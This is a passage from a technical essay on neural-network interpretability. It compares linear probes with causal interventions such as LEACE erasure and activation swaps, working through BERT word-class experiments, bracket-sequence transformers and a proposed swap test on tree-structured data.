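The fraction estimates how strongly h expresses the label, and the formula subtracts that amount along d. Reading and removal therefore use different directions. In the earlier example, where "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (1, 1), the best probe for "cat" is (1, −1). If the two features are independent, LEACE reads along (1, −1) but subtracts along (1, 0), which replaces "cat" with its average and leaves "happy" unchanged. Projecting out (1, −1) would leave different averages for "cat" and "not cat", so "cat" would remain partly readable.

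*LEACE* repeated Elazar and co-workers' word-class experiment on BERT, erasing information about 18 word classes from one layer at a time. This removed 17 of the 768 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left word class somewhat readable. With LEACE, the damage to masked-word prediction was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. With iterative projection it peaked at layer 6, which probably reflects the loss of 360 dimensions more than the loss of word class.

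Linear probes read word class best in layers before layer 11, where erasing it does the most damage, so the probe's layer profile doesn't show where BERT needs the information. The late peak in damage may not show this either. After an early erasure, later layers can work out the word class again from the word and its context, but after an erasure near the top, few layers are left to do so. The order was reversed in *Refit the Probe*'s bracket task, where removing one direction from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer decoder, did the most damage at layer 7 and the probe scored highest at layer 11.

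*LEACE* also erased word class at every layer of several decoders to stop later layers from restoring it, fitting each eraser to vectors that the earlier erasers had already altered. This raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so a study that used only that method would have greatly overestimated the importance of word class.

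### Erasing one scale without harming another

Labels at neighbouring scales are correlated, and this complicates erasure. Take the copying tree and a vector h = (x, y) that holds a token x and its parent y, each +1 or −1, with correlation 0.8. Erasing y with LEACE gives

h′ = (x − 0.8y, 0)

The token's coordinate has lost 64% of its variance. Nine times out of ten it is now ±0.2 instead of ±1, and the next layer may handle such a weak signal badly. If predictions get worse, the cause could be damage to short-scale information rather than the loss of long-scale information.

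Some information about the parent also remains. The sign of x − 0.8y is the token, which agrees with the parent 90% of the time. A linear probe fitted by cross-entropy can't exploit this, because the coordinate is nine times as large in the rare cases where the two disagree. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can be informative even when the class averages are equal, if it is judged by ranking instead of a convex loss. A probe with a hidden layer could recover the parent exactly, since the four combinations of x and y give four different values: 0.2, 1.8, −0.2 and −1.8.

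For a long-scale label it makes more sense to aim for the floor than for chance. One way is to erase only the part of the parent that the token doesn't linearly predict, y − 0.8x. LEACE also works for such numerical targets, and here it gives

h′ = (x, 0.8x)

The token is intact, and the second coordinate contains only what the token already implies about the parent. In a larger tree, one would subtract the contribution of all the lower nodes, as in the joint regression described earlier. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a related method, SPLINCE, which erases one label while preserving the vectors' covariance with another label. It might also preserve the short-scale information, but it changes the vectors more than LEACE does.

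### Bracket depth and the matching bracket

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) looked for variables that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. They trained two-layer, one-head transformers to predict the next token in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 to 40 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10 to 18. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The base models were 98.2 to 100% accurate on pairs at least ten positions apart.

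In the base model with 64 coordinates, a linear probe's predictions of the current depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. For the distance between brackets in the nesting tree, the correlation was 0.35, and the predictions had a larger squared error than always guessing the average, so calling this distance "decodable" overstates the result. Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy in the four harder versions of the task. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions. But blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its match lowered accuracy by 0.967 in the harder versions, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random attention link.

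The attention result is convincing, but the claim that the models don't use depth and distance is weaker. Accuracy is measured on the *type* of the closing bracket, which doesn't depend on depth. Depth matters for whether a bracket must close, because the generator always closes one at the maximum depth. The probes also read the output of the last layer. If the removal was done there, it came after the last attention step and couldn't have affected the search for the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed only eight of the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78. They conclude that attention probably does use this geometry.

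The removal also did not reliably erase the information it targeted. A probe on the last layer identified the type of the open bracket with 100% accuracy, yet removing that probe's directions did far less harm than blocking attention. The model predicts the closing bracket from this same vector, so the vector must still have encoded the type after the removal. Sharma and colleagues do not report refitting a probe afterwards, which would have detected the remaining information.

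*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and one more colleague, reached a different result for decoders that find paths through small binary trees. They removed six directions that encoded depth and distance in the tree from one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model. This hurt accuracy about as much as removing the six directions of greatest variance in its written reasoning. On arithmetic word problems, removing the distance directions lowered the accuracy of a chat model of the same size by 34 percentage points, compared with 6 for random directions. For a reasoning model, the drop was only 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. How much a model uses these directions evidently depends on the model and the task.

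A probe can also perform poorly on vectors that the model relies on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied image encoders trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the objects' vectors strongly influenced the count, although probes read the count from them poorly. In the last layer, probes read the count well, but the vectors had no influence on it. If the model takes its answer from the classification token, as image encoders often do, the architecture explains why the objects' vectors had no influence in the last layer.

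### Swapping in another value

Erasure asks what happens without a variable, a situation the model never met in training. A swap gives it a different value, so one can predict how the output should change as well as whether it should. The researcher runs the model on a second input, the source, and copies across the part of the vector that encodes the variable:

h′ = h + P(h_source − h)

Here P projects onto the directions that encode the variable. If P keeps every direction, the intervention replaces the whole vector, which researchers call activation patching. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored vectors from the original sequence at the position where it made the prediction. Restoring the vector just before the second layer's attention recovered none of the original prediction, while restoring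 it just after recovered all of it. The full recovery is guaranteed, because no later step brings in information from other positions. The failure before attention is informative because it shows that the type of the matching bracket had not yet reached that position.

Mohammadpour and Franke made a more exacting prediction for their small decoders. After attention, one direction in the vector shows which value of the parent the tokens so far favour. They added multiples of this direction in 45 trained models and measured two outputs, the probability of the parent's symbol and that of the second child's. If each child matches its parent with probability p, Bayes's rule requires

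2P(child) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P(parent) − 1)

For example, with p = 0.8, an edit that raises the parent to 0.9 should raise the child to 0.74. The outputs stayed close to this relation across the range of edits. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because arbitrary damage would be unlikely to move two outputs in the right proportion. However, the tree has only one level, and the parent appears among the tokens.

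### A proposed test for tree data

Garnier-Brun and colleagues' encoders would allow the same kind of test at several length scales. What follows is a proposal, not an experiment they ran. Take a 16-token sequence with token 3 masked. Tokens 1 and 2 form the neighbouring pair, and in the hand-built scheme for belief propagation their parent reaches token 3 through the attention in layer 2. The test would have four steps:

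1. After layer 1, find the directions that encode the parent in the vectors of tokens 1 and 2, allowing for its correlation with the tokens.
2. Replace the encoded parent in both vectors with a different symbol taken from another sequence, and leave the rest of each vector alone.
3. Run layers 2 to 4 and record the probabilities for token 3.
4. Run belief propagation with the same change, fixing that parent to the new symbol, and compare the two distributions.

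Copying the whole vectors would be a poor substitute for the partial swap because it is nearly the same as changing tokens 1 and 2 in the input. An encoder whose outputs match exact inference will respond correctly to new tokens however it works inside. The partial swap creates a conflict between the old tokens and the new parent. Given the parent, tokens 1 and 2 provide no further evidence about token 3, so belief propagation would change its prediction to match the new parent. An encoder that works directly from the tokens would keep its old prediction.

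A four-token copying tree shows roughly how large the effect should be. If tokens 1, 2 and 4 are all +1, the best prediction gives token 3 a probability of 0.880 of being +1. The leaves of this tree don't determine the parent, so the test swaps the evidence about the parent. Swapping in the evidence from a (−1, −1) pair should lower the probability to 0.640. Two good controls are swapping in the evidence from another (+1, +1) pair, which should change nothing, and swapping an equal number of random directions.

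For height 2, one would edit the four vectors of the neighbouring block after layer 2, and continue in the same way for greater heights. Repeating each swap at every layer would also show when the model uses the information. Once token 3 has received the parent, editing tokens 1 and 2 should no longer matter, even if a probe can still read the parent from them perfectly. The results at each layer could then be compared with the probe's.

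The main risk is that the edited vectors are unlike any that occur in the encoder's normal processing. In the filtered tree, the tokens determine the parent, so a vector with the tokens of one pair and the parent of another never occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push vectors outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that normal processing doesn't use, and so give misleading confirmation. It helps to compare the edited vectors with natural ones and to test a quantitative prediction like the one above, which the effects of such pathways are less likely to match.

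### What a null result permits

If the output doesn't change, one should calculate how large a change to expect before concluding that the encoder ignores the variable. In the four-token tree, the best guess for token 3 is the value of token 4, whatever tokens 1 and 2 are. Erasing all the evidence from the first pair would therefore leave accuracy at 0.82 even if the encoder had used that evidence perfectly. Cross-entropy would rise from 0.641 to 0.680 bits, a difference that is easy to miss with a small test set. A swap is more sensitive because it changes individual probabilities by a large amount.

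The edit must also reach every copy of the information. In an encoder, the vectors of all the tokens in a block may encode the same ancestor, so after an edit to a single vector, attention can still retrieve the ancestor from the others. The information can also travel by another route. When Sharma and colleagues trained their architecture on subject–verb agreement, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and the model failed only when they blocked attention in both layers.

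A null result shows that the model doesn't need the linearly readable form of a variable at the edited layer for the measured output, if three conditions hold. A refitted probe must do no better than baseline after the edit, the edit must cover every position that could supply the variable, and the test must have been able to detect the expected change. Even then, the model may still use a nonlinear form of the variable or rebuild it from the tokens in a later layer.
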